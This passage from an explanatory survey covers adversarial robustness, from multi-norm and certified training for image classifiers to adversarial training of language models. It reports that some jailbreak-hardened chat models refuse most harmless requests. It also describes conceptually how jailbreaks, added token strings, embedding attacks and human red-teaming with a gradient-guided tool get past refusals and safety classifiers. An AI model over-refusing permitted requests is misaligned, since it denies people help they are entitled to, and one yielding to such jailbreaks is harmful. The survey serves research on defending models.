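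On MNIST, training on l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks together worked much worse. Gradient-free attacks reduced accuracy to 52%, because the network had learned threshold filters like those in the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues. An l1 or l2 attacker can push a black pixel past the threshold, but the gradient for that pixel is zero, so PGD does not find this change. Training on strong gradient-based attacks had thus led the network to mask its gradients.

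High union accuracy also doesn't protect against combined attacks. Tramèr and Boneh let the attacker split her budget, for example using half the rotation and half the pixel change. This lowered the accuracy of the network trained on both from 65.7% to 56.0%. Mixing l-infinity and l1 changes lowered accuracy less, from 61.1% to 58.0%.

Later methods have improved union accuracy only slowly. Jin and colleagues added their penalty on correlated weights to a multi-norm method from 2024 and tested an 18-layer network on CIFAR-10 with budgets of 8/255 for l-infinity, 1.5 for l2 and 12 for l1:

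| Method | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tramèr and Boneh | 74.6% | 42.9% | 35.7% | 50.3% | 35.6% |
| 2024 method | 74.4% | 43.4% | 37.2% | 51.1% | 37.1% |
| With correlation penalty | 74.9% | 43.4% | 37.6% | 52.6% | 37.5% |

Union accuracy almost equals accuracy under l2, the hardest norm here, so when the model classifies an image correctly under the l2 attack, it nearly always does so under the other two.

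*Robust CurveMoE* (2026) uses several expert networks and chooses among them for each input. Its union accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. MSD, the method from *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models*, reached 15.21% and 35.84%.

### Limiting how different a picture looks

Training on a list of attacks leaves out any attack that isn't on the list. Laidlaw and colleagues instead tried to cover every change that people wouldn't notice. Nobody can compute exactly how different two pictures look to a person, so they used LPIPS, a distance based on the internal features of an image network:

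1. Run both pictures through the network and record the outputs of its layers.
2. Rescale the outputs so that neither strong activations nor large layers dominate.
3. Join the rescaled outputs of each picture into one long list, φ(x).
4. Take the Euclidean distance between the two lists, d(x, x′) = ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖₂.

Shifting a picture by one pixel can change many pixel values a lot while leaving most of these features similar, so the LPIPS distance between the two pictures can be small.

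To check LPIPS distance against human perception, the researchers showed people pairs of original and attacked pictures for one second each and asked whether they were the same. Across seven kinds of attack at three strengths, the share of "different" answers correlated closely with the average LPIPS distance computed from AlexNet features (r = 0.94).

Perceptual adversarial training (PAT) solves the usual min-max problem with d(x, x′) ≤ ε as the limit. Projecting back into this set is difficult, so the attacker maximises

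highest wrong score − correct score − λ · max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

The penalty is zero inside the limit and grows with the distance beyond it. One version of PAT computes the distance from the classifier's own features, and another uses the features of a separate AlexNet.

These are accuracies on CIFAR-10. Neither version of PAT trained on any of the four attacks in the union. LPA is a stronger form of PAT's own attack and uses AlexNet to measure the distance.

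| Training | Clean | L-infinity | L2 | StAdv | Recolouring | Union of four | LPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity PGD | 86.8% | 49.0% | 19.2% | 4.8% | 54.5% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| All four, maximum rule | 84.0% | 25.7% | 30.5% | 40.0% | 63.8% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| PAT, own features | 82.4% | 30.2% | 34.9% | 46.4% | 71.0% | 21.9% | 2.1% |
| PAT, AlexNet | 71.6% | 28.7% | 33.3% | 64.5% | 67.5% | 27.8% | 9.8% |

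PAT matched or beat training directly on all four attacks and took about a quarter of the time. On ImageNet-100, its accuracy against a union of five attacks was 32.5%, compared with 12.3% for l2 training and 0.5% for l-infinity training.

This is good evidence that robustness can extend to unseen attacks, but the broader protection came with losses in accuracy. With its own features, PAT lost 18.8 points of l-infinity accuracy compared with PGD training. With AlexNet, it also lost 15.2 points of clean accuracy. LPA still fools both networks on most pictures, and patches lie outside the threat model because people can see them.

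### Pictures from a different source

Li and colleagues also measured robustness when the attack stays the same but the pictures change. For each dataset, their benchmark uses four alternative collections of pictures with the same classes, and 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. Robust accuracy was lower than on the ordinary test pictures, by an average of 18 points for CIFAR-10 models trained at 8/255 and 27 points for ImageNet models trained at 4/255.

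For most kinds of shift, a model's robust accuracy on ordinary test pictures is a good predictor of its robust accuracy on shifted ones. According to OODRobustBench's website, RobustBench had already shown such a trend, but only for three shifts and 39 models. Of two networks from earlier sections, the one-step network of Wong and colleagues falls from 43.3% robust accuracy on ordinary pictures to 25.3% on shifted ones, and the larger network of Wang's team falls from 70.7% to 44.4%. Between these two networks, each extra point of robust accuracy on ordinary pictures comes with about 0.7 points on shifted ones, so the gap widens as models improve.

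Extending the line through these two networks to 100% robust accuracy on ordinary pictures gives about 65% on shifted ones. Using all their models, Li and colleagues estimate a ceiling of 66% for CIFAR-10 and 43% for ImageNet. These are long extrapolations that assume future methods will follow the same trend. The trend is also weak for some shifts, including fog and noise. One method lost 46 points of robust accuracy under Gaussian noise, while the average loss was 9.

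The same study tested six unseen attacks on unshifted pictures. Robustness to l-infinity attacks predicted robustness to recolouring well, but was almost unrelated to robustness to StAdv or LPA. Average robust accuracy over the six attacks was 43.3% for the AlexNet version of PAT and 27.9% for PGD training. This comparison favours PAT, because two of the six attacks use its distance measure. PAT's protection against unseen attacks didn't carry over to shifted pictures. When these were attacked with the usual l-infinity budget, PAT had only 16.8% robust accuracy, compared with 30.2% for PGD training on a smaller network.

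Methods designed for corrupted pictures don't solve the problem either. The top method on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard classified 83.5% of shifted pictures correctly without an attack, but only 0.5% under attack.

### How many directions a class covers

Adversarial training controls a network's answers only near the training pictures. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, asked which other inputs a network confidently assigns to a class. They define a network's perceptual manifold for a class such as "cat" as the set of all possible inputs that the network gives that label with a probability above 90%.

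To sample this set, they start from random pixel noise and take gradient steps that raise the probability of "cat" until it passes 90%. Then they measure how many directions the samples spread in. If λ₁, λ₂, … are the eigenvalues of the samples' covariance matrix, which give the variance along independent directions, the participation ratio is

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Variances of 1, 1 and 0 give a dimension of 2. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give only 1.4, because one direction dominates.

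The participation ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for a standard CIFAR-10 network, compared with about 10 for real photographs of a single class. A second measure, based on the distances from each sample to its two nearest neighbours, gave at least 500 for the network and about 20 for photographs. On ImageNet, a standard network's participation ratio was over 130,000 out of 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs.

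Salvatore and colleagues argue that this explains adversarial examples. A set that extends in almost every direction fills much of the space of possible pictures, so any picture of a dog lies close to one that the network confidently calls a cat. They illustrate this with random ellipsoids in 3,072 dimensions. As the ellipsoid's dimension rises from very low to the maximum, its average squared distance from a random picture falls from about 500 to about 50. But the largest change allowed at 8/255 has a squared length of only about 3, so the ellipsoids show that the distance shrinks as dimension rises but don't explain why attacks succeed with changes that small.

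Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with higher robust accuracy tended to have lower-dimensional manifolds that lay farther from random noise. Even the most robust networks had a dimension of about 250, measured by participation ratio. Most samples looked like noise to people, but a network with 71.07% robust accuracy produced a recognisable horse, dog and deer for classes with participation ratios between 80 and 140.

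The trend is a correlation, but the paper's title claims that robustness requires lower dimension. None of the 18 networks was trained specifically to reduce the dimension, so adversarial training may lower it as a side effect. A direct test would be to reduce the dimension by some other means and check whether robustness rises.

A high participation ratio may also partly reflect how easily the network is fooled. The samples start as noise, and if a tiny change is enough to make the network confidently classify them as "cat", they remain almost pure noise and so spread in almost every direction.

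The comparison with people is also uneven, because Salvatore and colleagues measured only natural photographs, which are a small part of the set of all pictures that people would call cats. That set also extends in every direction, since a person who recognises a cat in a photograph still recognises it with a little noise on every pixel.

### Do robust models categorise pictures as people do?

People sometimes share a robust network's mistakes on attacked pictures, which might suggest that its categories resemble theirs. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, tested this on generated pictures that lie outside the small regions covered by adversarial training. They used four ImageNet classifiers trained on attacks at 4/255:

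1. Choose two of the classifiers and assign each a different class, such as lion and race car.
2. Search for a picture that each classifier confidently assigns to its own class. The search adjusts the inputs of an image generator by trial and error, without gradients, so gradient masking can't affect it.
3. Show the picture to ten people and ask each to choose between the two labels.

The experiment used 1,008 pictures and 60 participants. Each model matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on pictures designed to make it disagree with another classifier. The majority vote of the other nine people matched a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even on pictures where all ten people agreed, the models matched their choice close to 50% of the time.

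By design, the average over the four models has to be 50%, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and exactly one of them matches each person's choice. But the design didn't force every model to score close to 50%. If one of the four had categorised the pictures as people do, it would have scored about 86% and the others less. None of them was clearly closer to people than the rest.

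The better evidence comes from 17 other robust models that were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The gap may be smaller on ordinary photographs, because these pictures were chosen to make robust classifiers disagree.

Adversarial training may still bring models' judgments somewhat closer to people's. In an earlier study on smaller images, which Reznik and colleagues cite, people tended to side with the robust network when it disagreed with an ordinary one. But among the 17 models, those with higher accuracy under PGD did not agree significantly more with people.

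## Can training come with a guarantee?

An attack can miss the worst allowed change, so the loss it finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and minimising it gives no guarantee. Certified training minimises an upper bound instead. If this bound on a picture's cross-entropy is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the model is guaranteed to classify the picture correctly under every allowed change.

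*On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) describes a test of a small network on a handwritten 8. With a budget of 0.1, 200 steps of PGD from ten random starts failed to fool the network, but an exhaustive search found an allowed change that made it classify the image as a 2.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove, after training, that no allowed change alters a prediction. Complete verifiers can settle every case, but their running time may grow exponentially with the size of the network. Incomplete verifiers are faster but sometimes fail to prove a true statement. Certified accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model classifies correctly and for which the verifier finds a proof.

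PGD-trained networks are very hard to verify. In *CTBENCH*, a benchmark of certified training, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) gave a leading verifier 1,000 seconds for each of ten pictures and got no proofs. They list the certified accuracy of these networks as about zero, which reflects the missing proofs and doesn't show that attacks succeed.

### Intervals through a small network

Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes an upper bound by tracking the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network can take. Suppose the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and constants b have centres μ and can move by up to r in either direction. The outputs then have

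centre = Wμ + b, radius = |W| r

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU replaces any negative end of an interval with zero.

Take two inputs, 0.5 and 0.4, and a budget of 0.1. The first layer computes their sum and their difference:

- The sum has centre 0.9 and radius 0.2, so it lies between 0.7 and 1.1. The ReLU leaves it unchanged.
- The difference has centre 0.1 and radius 0.2, so it lies between −0.1 and 0.3. The ReLU cuts this to between 0 and 0.3.

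The last layer subtracts the second value from the first, then subtracts 0.5. The result is the margin, and the answer is correct if the margin is positive. Without an attack, the margin is 0.9 − 0.1 − 0.5 = 0.3. IBP's lower bound is 0.7 − 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.1, so IBP can't prove that the answer is safe.

It is safe, though, because the true minimum is +0.1. IBP combines the smallest sum with the largest difference, and no input produces both, because the first input would have to be 0.4 for the smallest sum and 0.6 for the largest difference. With half the budget, the lower bound rises to +0.1 and the proof succeeds.

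Each further layer adds to this error. Suppose a deeper network repeats the sum-and-difference layer, with values large enough that the ReLUs change nothing. Two such layers turn inputs a and b into 2a and 2b, so the true ranges double. But IBP doubles the width of its intervals at every layer, so they are four times as wide after two layers. After ten layers, they are 32 times as wide as the true ranges. Mao and colleagues note that the error grows exponentially with depth in real networks as well.

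### Training on the upper bound

To turn the intervals into a loss, Gowal and colleagues build a list of worst-case scores ẑ, with the lower bound for the correct label and the upper bound for every other label. The training loss is

L = κ · ℓ(clean scores, y) + (1 − κ) · ℓ(ẑ, y)

where κ sets the weight of clean accuracy. In the small example, the cross-entropy is 0.55 without an attack and 0.64 for the worst allowed change, while the upper bound is 0.74. Training can lower this bound by making the network more robust or by making the intervals tighter.

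Training at the full budget from the start is unstable. Gowal and colleagues therefore begin with ε = 0 and κ = 1, which is ordinary training, and gradually raise ε to its target while lowering κ to 1/2. Jung and Szyller, who trained a related method for their audit, raised ε in equal steps to 8/255 over the first 100 of 200 passes through the data. Newer schedules often raise ε exponentially at first and then linearly.

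During this process, the network adapts to the crude bounds. For a CIFAR-10 network trained this way at 8/255, IBP alone gave an upper limit of 68.44% on the robust error, and a solver that needs far more computation lowered it only to 67.96%. Computing the intervals takes only about as much work as two forward passes. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 with IBP and 8.5 with seven-step PGD.

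Oddly, training on tighter bounds tends to give worse networks, apparently because the loss changes more abruptly and is harder to minimise. CROWN-IBP compromises by using intervals inside the network and a tighter linear approximation for the final scores. This method produced the early certified model on RobustBench, which has 32.24% certified and 44.73% clean accuracy.

### Small boxes around attacked points

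More recent methods combine attacks with intervals. SABR computes intervals for only a small part of the allowed set:

1. Attack the picture with PGD.
2. Place a small box around the altered picture, moving it if necessary so that it stays within the budget.
3. Propagate this box through the network with IBP and train on the resulting loss.

In the example above, PGD lowers the second input to 0.3. A box half as wide as the full one then covers 0.45 to 0.55 for the first input and 0.3 to 0.4 for the second. For this smaller box, IBP gives a lower bound of 0 on the margin, between the true minimum of +0.1 and the full box's bound of −0.1. The loss is 0.69, compared with 0.64 at the true minimum and 0.74 for the full box.

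MTL-IBP gets a similar effect by mixing two losses, α · (IBP loss) + (1 − α) · (PGD loss). TAPS splits the network, using IBP for the first part and PGD for the second, so that IBP's overestimate and PGD's underestimate partly cancel.

Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) introduced AD-CERT in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*. The method first trains a teacher network on PGD attacks. A second network of the same design then sees attacked pictures and learns to match the teacher's predictions for the clean versions, while an IBP term keeps the second network's intervals tight. Lowering the weight of the IBP term raised clean accuracy. It also raised certified accuracy at first, but below a certain weight certified accuracy collapsed.

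None of these mixed losses is an upper bound on the worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not prove that the model is robust. The guarantee comes from the verifier, which checks the full perturbation budget for each image after training.

### How much can be certified on CIFAR-10?

Melis and colleagues compare AD-CERT with earlier methods, mostly using Mao and colleagues' results:

| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
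|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 48.51% | 35.28% |
| SABR | 77.86% | 63.61% | 52.71% | 35.34% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 54.28% | 35.41% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 53.69% | 35.84% |
| SortNet | 67.72% | 56.94% | 54.84% | 40.39% |

SortNet leads in certified accuracy at 8/255 but not at 2/255. It replaces ReLUs with a design in which no score can change by more than the largest change to any pixel value, so the guarantee is partly built in.

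Among the ReLU networks, the mixed losses help a lot at 2/255 but hardly at all at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues had already reached about 32% certified accuracy at 8/255 in 2018. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, tuned four methods with the same automatic search and concluded that progress at large budgets has stalled. Their well-tuned plain IBP reached 50.98% clean and 35.35% certified accuracy at 8/255. Repeated runs of the same method varied by up to half a percentage point, more than AD-CERT's lead over MTL-IBP.

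The published figures are probably also too high. Kaulen and colleagues found that researchers commonly choose settings using test results. When Kaulen's team used separate validation images instead, the combination of clean and certified accuracy was worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

### A vote among noisy copies

Randomised smoothing gives a guarantee for a network of any size, because it uses only the network's answers. The smoothed classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of a picture and returns the network's most common answer. If an attacker changes the picture slightly, the distribution of noisy copies also shifts only slightly, so the share of copies that get each answer can't change much.

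Let p_A be the probability of the most common answer and p_B that of the runner-up. No change with an l2 length below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into standard deviations of a normal distribution, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is about 1.28. With σ = 0.25 and a vote of 90% to 10%, R is 0.32. A vote of 99% to 1% raises it to 0.58.

The true probabilities are unknown, so a program estimates them from a sample. Jung and Szyller used 10,000 noisy copies per picture and accepted a 0.1% chance of error. Even 10,000 identical answers would show only that p_A is at least 99.93%, which limits R to about 0.80 at σ = 0.25.

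The base network has to cope with noise, so Cohen and co-workers trained theirs on noisy pictures. Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, added attacks on the smoothed classifier:

1. Draw a few noise samples for each training picture.
2. Use PGD to find a change that lowers the correct label's average probability over the noisy copies.
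3. Add the same noise samples to the altered picture and train the base network on the results.

The attack has to average the probabilities before taking the logarithm. Suppose one change leaves the correct label with probabilities of 99% and 3% on two noisy copies, and another leaves it with 40% on both. The second does more damage to the smoothed classifier, because it lowers the average to 40% rather than 51%. But an attack that averaged the two cross-entropy losses would select the first change, because its average loss is 1.76 and the second's is 0.92. Earlier attacks that averaged the losses had been ineffective.

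These are certified accuracies on CIFAR-10, each from the best network for that radius:

| l2 radius | Cohen | Salman | Salman, with unlabelled pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 61% | 73% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 43% | 58% | 63% |
| 1.0 | 22% | 38% | 40% |
| 2.0 | 7% | 18% | 19% |

Adversarial training roughly doubled the radius at which about 60% of pictures could be certified. The formula for R is the same in all three columns, so the gains come from better base networks. Ordinary adversarial training of the base network, which ignores the vote, gave noticeably lower certified accuracy.

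### An attacker who pays for distance

Sinha, Namkoong and Duchi (2017), in *Certifying Some Distributional Robustness with Principled Adversarial Training*, replaced the fixed budget with a price. For each training picture x₀, the attacker looks for the x that maximises

ℓ(x, y; θ) − γ · ‖x − x₀‖₂²

where γ is the price. Suppose that moving a picture by a distance t raises the loss by t + t². At a price of 3, the attacker's net gain is t − 2t², which has a single peak at t = 0.25 that gradient steps easily find. At a price of 0.5, the net gain is t + 0.5t², which keeps growing, so there is no peak to find.

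A large enough penalty on the attacker's changes therefore removes the main weakness of PGD training, which is that the inner search may miss the maximum. The maximum is also unique, so Danskin's theorem applies. However, the loss must be smooth, which rules out ReLUs, and a large penalty means that the attacker makes only small changes.

The certificate limits the average loss when an attacker shifts the whole data distribution at an average squared distance of at most ρ:

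average loss after the shift ≤ γρ + average of the attacker's maximum + sampling error

With γ = 2, ρ = 0.05 and an average maximum of 0.3, the limit is 0.4 plus the sampling error. This is a weak guarantee of accuracy, since a model with an average cross-entropy of 0.4 can still misclassify up to 58% of pictures. Sinha and colleagues also admit that the sampling error may be too large for security-critical use.

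The MNIST experiment used a penalty on perturbations that gave the attacker's problem a single maximum for 98% of the training images. The network kept at least 99% accuracy on clean images. It withstood small attacks better than a PGD-trained network did, but large attacks less well.

### What the guarantees cover, and why attack scores are higher

| | Interval methods | Randomised smoothing | Priced attacker |
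|---|---|---|---|
| Changes covered | All within an l-infinity budget | All within an l2 radius | Shifts with a limited average cost |
| What is guaranteed | The answer for one picture | The same, with a small chance of error | The average loss |
| Main cost | Up to 1,000 seconds of verification per picture | Thousands of network runs per picture | 5 to 10 times ordinary training time |

We can compare the first two on CIFAR-10 by converting between norms. An l-infinity budget of 2/255 allows changes with an l2 length of at most 0.43, so a smoothing certificate at radius 0.5 covers them all. Smoothing with unlabelled data certifies 63% of pictures at that radius, close to AD-CERT's 65.08%. At 8/255, the l2 length can reach 1.74, and the smoothed networks certify only about 25% of pictures at radius 1.75. In the other direction, an interval certificate at 8/255 guarantees an l2 radius of only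 0.03.

The highest certified accuracy at 8/255 is 40.39%, while the best attack-tested network on RobustBench reaches 73.71%. Much of this gap comes from scale, because researchers usually test certified training on a seven-layer network. On that network, Mao and colleagues measured 35.93% accuracy under attack at 8/255 for PGD training and 36.02% for MTL-IBP. A stronger form of adversarial training reached 42.48%.

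Interval methods also limit what the network can learn. The radius formula adds up the absolute values of the weights, so training for tight intervals keeps weights small even where larger ones would help to tell classes apart. AD-CERT's clean accuracy at 8/255 is 53.69%, about 20 points below its teacher's, and a network's accuracy under attack cannot exceed its clean accuracy. A better verifier could raise AD-CERT's proved accuracy of 35.84% by less than one point, because its accuracy under AutoAttack is 36.69%.

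## Does adversarial training work for text and language models?

An attacker can darken a pixel by 3%, but can't make such a small change to a word. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed vocabulary, and looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers. The gradient of the loss shows which way to move an embedding, but a small step in that direction almost always ends at a point that doesn't match any token's embedding.

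Searching only among real tokens avoids this problem but takes far longer. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 ways to fill 20 places in a text.

Text also has no natural perturbation budget within which the correct label stays the same, and the number of changed words is a poor guide to whether it does. For example, replacing "never" with "often" in "I was never bored" changes one word in four and reverses the sentiment, while rewording the whole sentence can preserve it.

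### Attacking the embeddings

Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, attacked the embeddings and didn't require the result to be readable text. Their classifier was an LSTM, a network that reads a text one word at a time. If s is the list of all the embeddings in a text, joined end to end, and g is the gradient of log p(y | s) with respect to s, the attack is

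r = −ε · g / ‖g‖₂

This is the l2 counterpart of FGSM. With a gradient of (0.3, −0.4), which has length 0.5, and ε = 5, the perturbation is (−3, 4). Training minimises the sum of the losses on the original and perturbed embeddings. For unlabelled texts, the researchers applied the VAT penalty, again to the embeddings, with a single power iteration.

The network could make this training ineffective by learning embeddings 100 times larger and next-layer weights 100 times smaller. Its predictions would stay the same, but a perturbation of length 5 would hardly affect them. To prevent this, Miyato and colleagues normalized the embeddings so that each dimension had a mean of zero and a variance of one over the words in the training texts.

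These are the test errors on five collections. IMDB, Elec and Rotten Tomatoes contain reviews, RCV1 contains news articles, and DBpedia contains Wikipedia pages.

| Data | Labelled texts | Unlabelled texts | Baseline | Adversarial | VAT | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 25,000 | 50,000 | 7.39% | 6.21% | 5.91% | 6.09% |
| Elec | 24,792 | 197,025 | 6.24% | 5.61% | 5.54% | 5.40% |
| RCV1 | 15,564 | 668,640 | 7.40% | 7.12% | 7.05% | 6.97% |
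| Rotten Tomatoes | 9,596 | 7,911,684 | 17.9% | 16.8% | 19.1% | 16.6% |
| DBpedia | 560,000 | none | 0.90% | 0.79% | 0.76% | – |

Every network, including the baseline, started from a language model trained on the labelled and unlabelled texts, so VAT's gains go beyond what pretraining on the extra texts provides. On IMDB, random perturbations of the embeddings lowered the error only to 6.78%, even with unlabelled texts. *Interpretable Adversarial Perturbation in Input Embedding Space for Text* (2018) re-implemented both methods and got similar IMDB errors, 6.12% for adversarial training and 5.69% for VAT.

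VAT alone made the Rotten Tomatoes classifier worse. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the labelled sentences were too few and too short, at about 20 words each. The penalty on millions of unlabelled texts would then have outweighed the loss on the labelled ones, and the network would have learned to give stable answers at the expense of correct ones.

### Better accuracy without resistance to rewording

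Part of the gain in accuracy seems to come from better embeddings. A language model gives "good" and "bad" similar embeddings because they fit into the same sentences. Adversarial training and VAT push words with opposite meanings apart, because a small change to an embedding must not switch a film review's classification between positive and negative. In the baseline network, "bad" was the third-closest word to "good". It was the 19th after adversarial training and the 21st after VAT.

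But a rough calculation shows that these perturbations are too small to represent replacing one word with another. An IMDB embedding has 256 dimensions, each with a variance of one, so its typical length is √256 = 16. An ε of 5 worked well on IMDB, but that is the size of the perturbation to the whole review. Spread evenly over an average review of 239 words, it moves each word's embedding by 5/√239, or about 0.3, which is 2% of the embedding's typical length.

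The attacker could not turn one word into another, even if she used the entire budget on it. In the baseline network, the cosine distance between "good" and "bad" was 0.361, or a distance of about 14 for embeddings of length 16. After adversarial training, the closest neighbour of "great" had a cosine distance of at least 0.159, or about 9. The training therefore covers a small region around each text that probably contains no other text, not even one that differs by a single synonym.

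Miyato and colleagues say they don't intend the method as a defence, because a perturbed embedding doesn't match any word and a real attacker can usually type only words.

### Human attackers

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*, set no perturbation budget and let people write whatever they liked. Their system added one sentence to an excerpt from a short story. That sentence was never supposed to add an injury to a character, so a classifier checked each proposed sentence and rejected any that seemed to describe one. The system failed when the classifier accepted a sentence that added an injury.

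The first classifier trained on 166,210 excerpts with continuations, mostly from fan fiction, which paid contractors had labelled. Three rounds of attacks followed:

1. Contractors wrote injurious passages that the classifier rated as safe, which gave 1,492 training examples.
2. GPT-3, a language model, paraphrased those passages. The researchers kept the paraphrases that still got past the classifier, had people label them, and added 12,514 to the training set.
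3. Contractors rewrote passages with a tool that used the classifier's gradient to highlight the most influential words and suggested replacements that lowered the injury score. This gave another 4,904 examples.

After each round, the researchers trained a new classifier on data that included all the attacks so far. They removed one ordinary example for each attack they added, so the differences between classifiers aren't due to a larger training set.

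Contractors then needed about twice as long to find a new failure:

| | Before adversarial training | After all three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| With the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |

The 95% confidence interval for the increase without the tool is 1.5 to 3.5 times. Doubling the effort an attack takes is real progress, but an attacker with the tool still needs less than half an hour.

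The failure rate on ordinary text did not improve. On about 100,000 new passages, 2,447 of which contained injuries, the classifier missed two before adversarial training and two afterwards. With so few misses, the test could hardly have detected even a large improvement. Much of both classifiers' reliability came from a very strict threshold. They rejected any continuation with an injury score above about 0.2%, and so threw out about a quarter of the harmless passages. Readers still rated the filtered stories about as highly as unfiltered ones.

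The failures that contractors found after training tended to be milder, such as a death that the text only implied, though this is based on only ten passages per classifier, rated by one researcher. When members of the research team used the tool, they found failures with direct injuries. The times in the table therefore depend on who is attacking, much as robust accuracy depends on the attack. The classifier may also have learned to recognise the contractors' habits, which would slow them down without helping against anyone else.

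Ziegler and colleagues used a classifier with 304 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. They expected a larger one to make fewer mistakes but thought the basic problem would remain.

### The training loop for a chat model

A chat model produces free text instead of choosing from a fixed list of labels. Its developers train it to refuse harmful requests, and attackers look for wordings, called jailbreaks, that make it comply anyway. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024) describe how the min-max loop applies to chat models. Each training example consists of a harmful request x, a refusal y and a harmful answer h.

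1. Hold the model fixed and search for an allowed change δ to the request that makes the harmful answer more likely.
2. Compute −log p(y | x + δ), which falls as the refusal becomes more likely under attack.
3. Compute log p(h | x + δ), which falls as the harmful answer becomes less likely.
4. Take an ordinary request and compute the usual training loss on a helpful answer to it.
5. Update the weights to lower the sum of the three losses.

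Mazeika and co-workers introduced these losses with their method R2D2. They found the fourth step necessary because a model can satisfy the second and third by refusing every request. The game isn't zero-sum, since the attacker optimizes only for the harmful answer while the defender must also stay helpful.

The loss in step 3 has no lower limit. Reducing the harmful answer's probability from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the loss by 13.8, although the model would almost never give that answer in either case. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore set cut-off values so that training doesn't push the second and third losses too far.

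*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives the earlier method's loss as −log(1 − p(h | x + δ)), which can't fall below zero. Xhonneux and colleagues also tried this loss but couldn't find a model that was both robust and reasonably useful, possibly because the loss is already tiny when the harmful answer is merely unlikely. At a probability of 1%, the loss is about 0.01, so further training can barely reduce it.

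Their second algorithm, CAPO, compares the probabilities of the refusal and the harmful answer with those from the original model. This discourages the trained model from changing too much, so CAPO doesn't need ordinary conversations as training data.

### Where to attack, and at what cost

R2D2 attacks the model with real text, searching for a string of tokens that makes a harmful answer more likely when added to the end of a request. A single full search can take hundreds of thousands of runs of the model, so R2D2 updates its attacks only every few training steps. According to *MixAT* (2025), R2D2 still takes more than 100 GPU-hours for a model with seven billion parameters.

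Xhonneux and colleagues' first algorithm, CAT, takes ten gradient steps on the embeddings instead. The limit on each token's perturbation is between 5% and 10% of the average size of an embedding. They calculate that R2D2 takes about 128 times as much computation as CAT per attack and 299 times as much for the whole training run.

Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the activations, the numbers that pass between a network's layers. The attack is again a gradient search in a continuous space, but it remains the most expensive part of training. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, estimate that eight attack steps account for about two thirds of the computation. They worked with language models used as classifiers, and reduced the cost in two ways:

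- They computed the attacks on a smaller copy of the model, which leaves out the 25% of units in its feed-forward blocks that matter least to the loss. This alone saved about 20% of the computation per training step.
- They froze the model and trained only a small correction to its activations, with 0.0118% as many trainable parameters.

Together, the changes saved an average of 29.6%, with a loss of robustness that the paper describes as moderate. The correction has to cover several tokens at the end of the text. If it covers only the last one, the model's attention mechanism, which lets each token draw on earlier ones, carries the disturbance from the uncorrected tokens into the final answer.

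*Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (Zhang, Birrell and colleagues, 2026) introduces WARDEN, which keeps the embedding attacks but gives more weight to the examples on which they do the most damage. It also limits how uneven the weights can become.

### Robustness and needless refusals

Robustness to perturbed embeddings helps against real text attacks only if the two kinds of attack exploit similar weaknesses. *MixAT* tests how similar these weaknesses are and trains against both kinds of attack. In some batches, it replaces the harmful requests with persuasive rephrasings prepared by another method, then perturbs their embeddings. In the rest, it perturbs the embeddings of the original requests. Perturbing a rephrased request can reach parts of the embedding space that are too far away to reach by perturbing the original.

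The table below shows results for Zephyr-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The next two columns give the share of harmless requests that the model answered, first for plain requests and then for ones that sound dangerous. The last three give the share of harmful requests for which an attack succeeded. "Any attack" is the share for which at least one of seven methods worked, including simply asking, so it corresponds to one minus the union accuracy used for images.

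| Training | MMLU | Plain requests answered | Alarming-sounding requests answered | Rephrasing succeeded | Added string succeeded | Any attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 56.2% | 100.0% | 98.8% | 87.5% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| R2D2 (text) | 56.1% | 30.0% | 33.6% | 65.0% | 0.0% | 77.5% |
| CAT (embeddings) | 54.8% | 97.5% | 50.8% | 40.0% | 5.0% | 70.0% |
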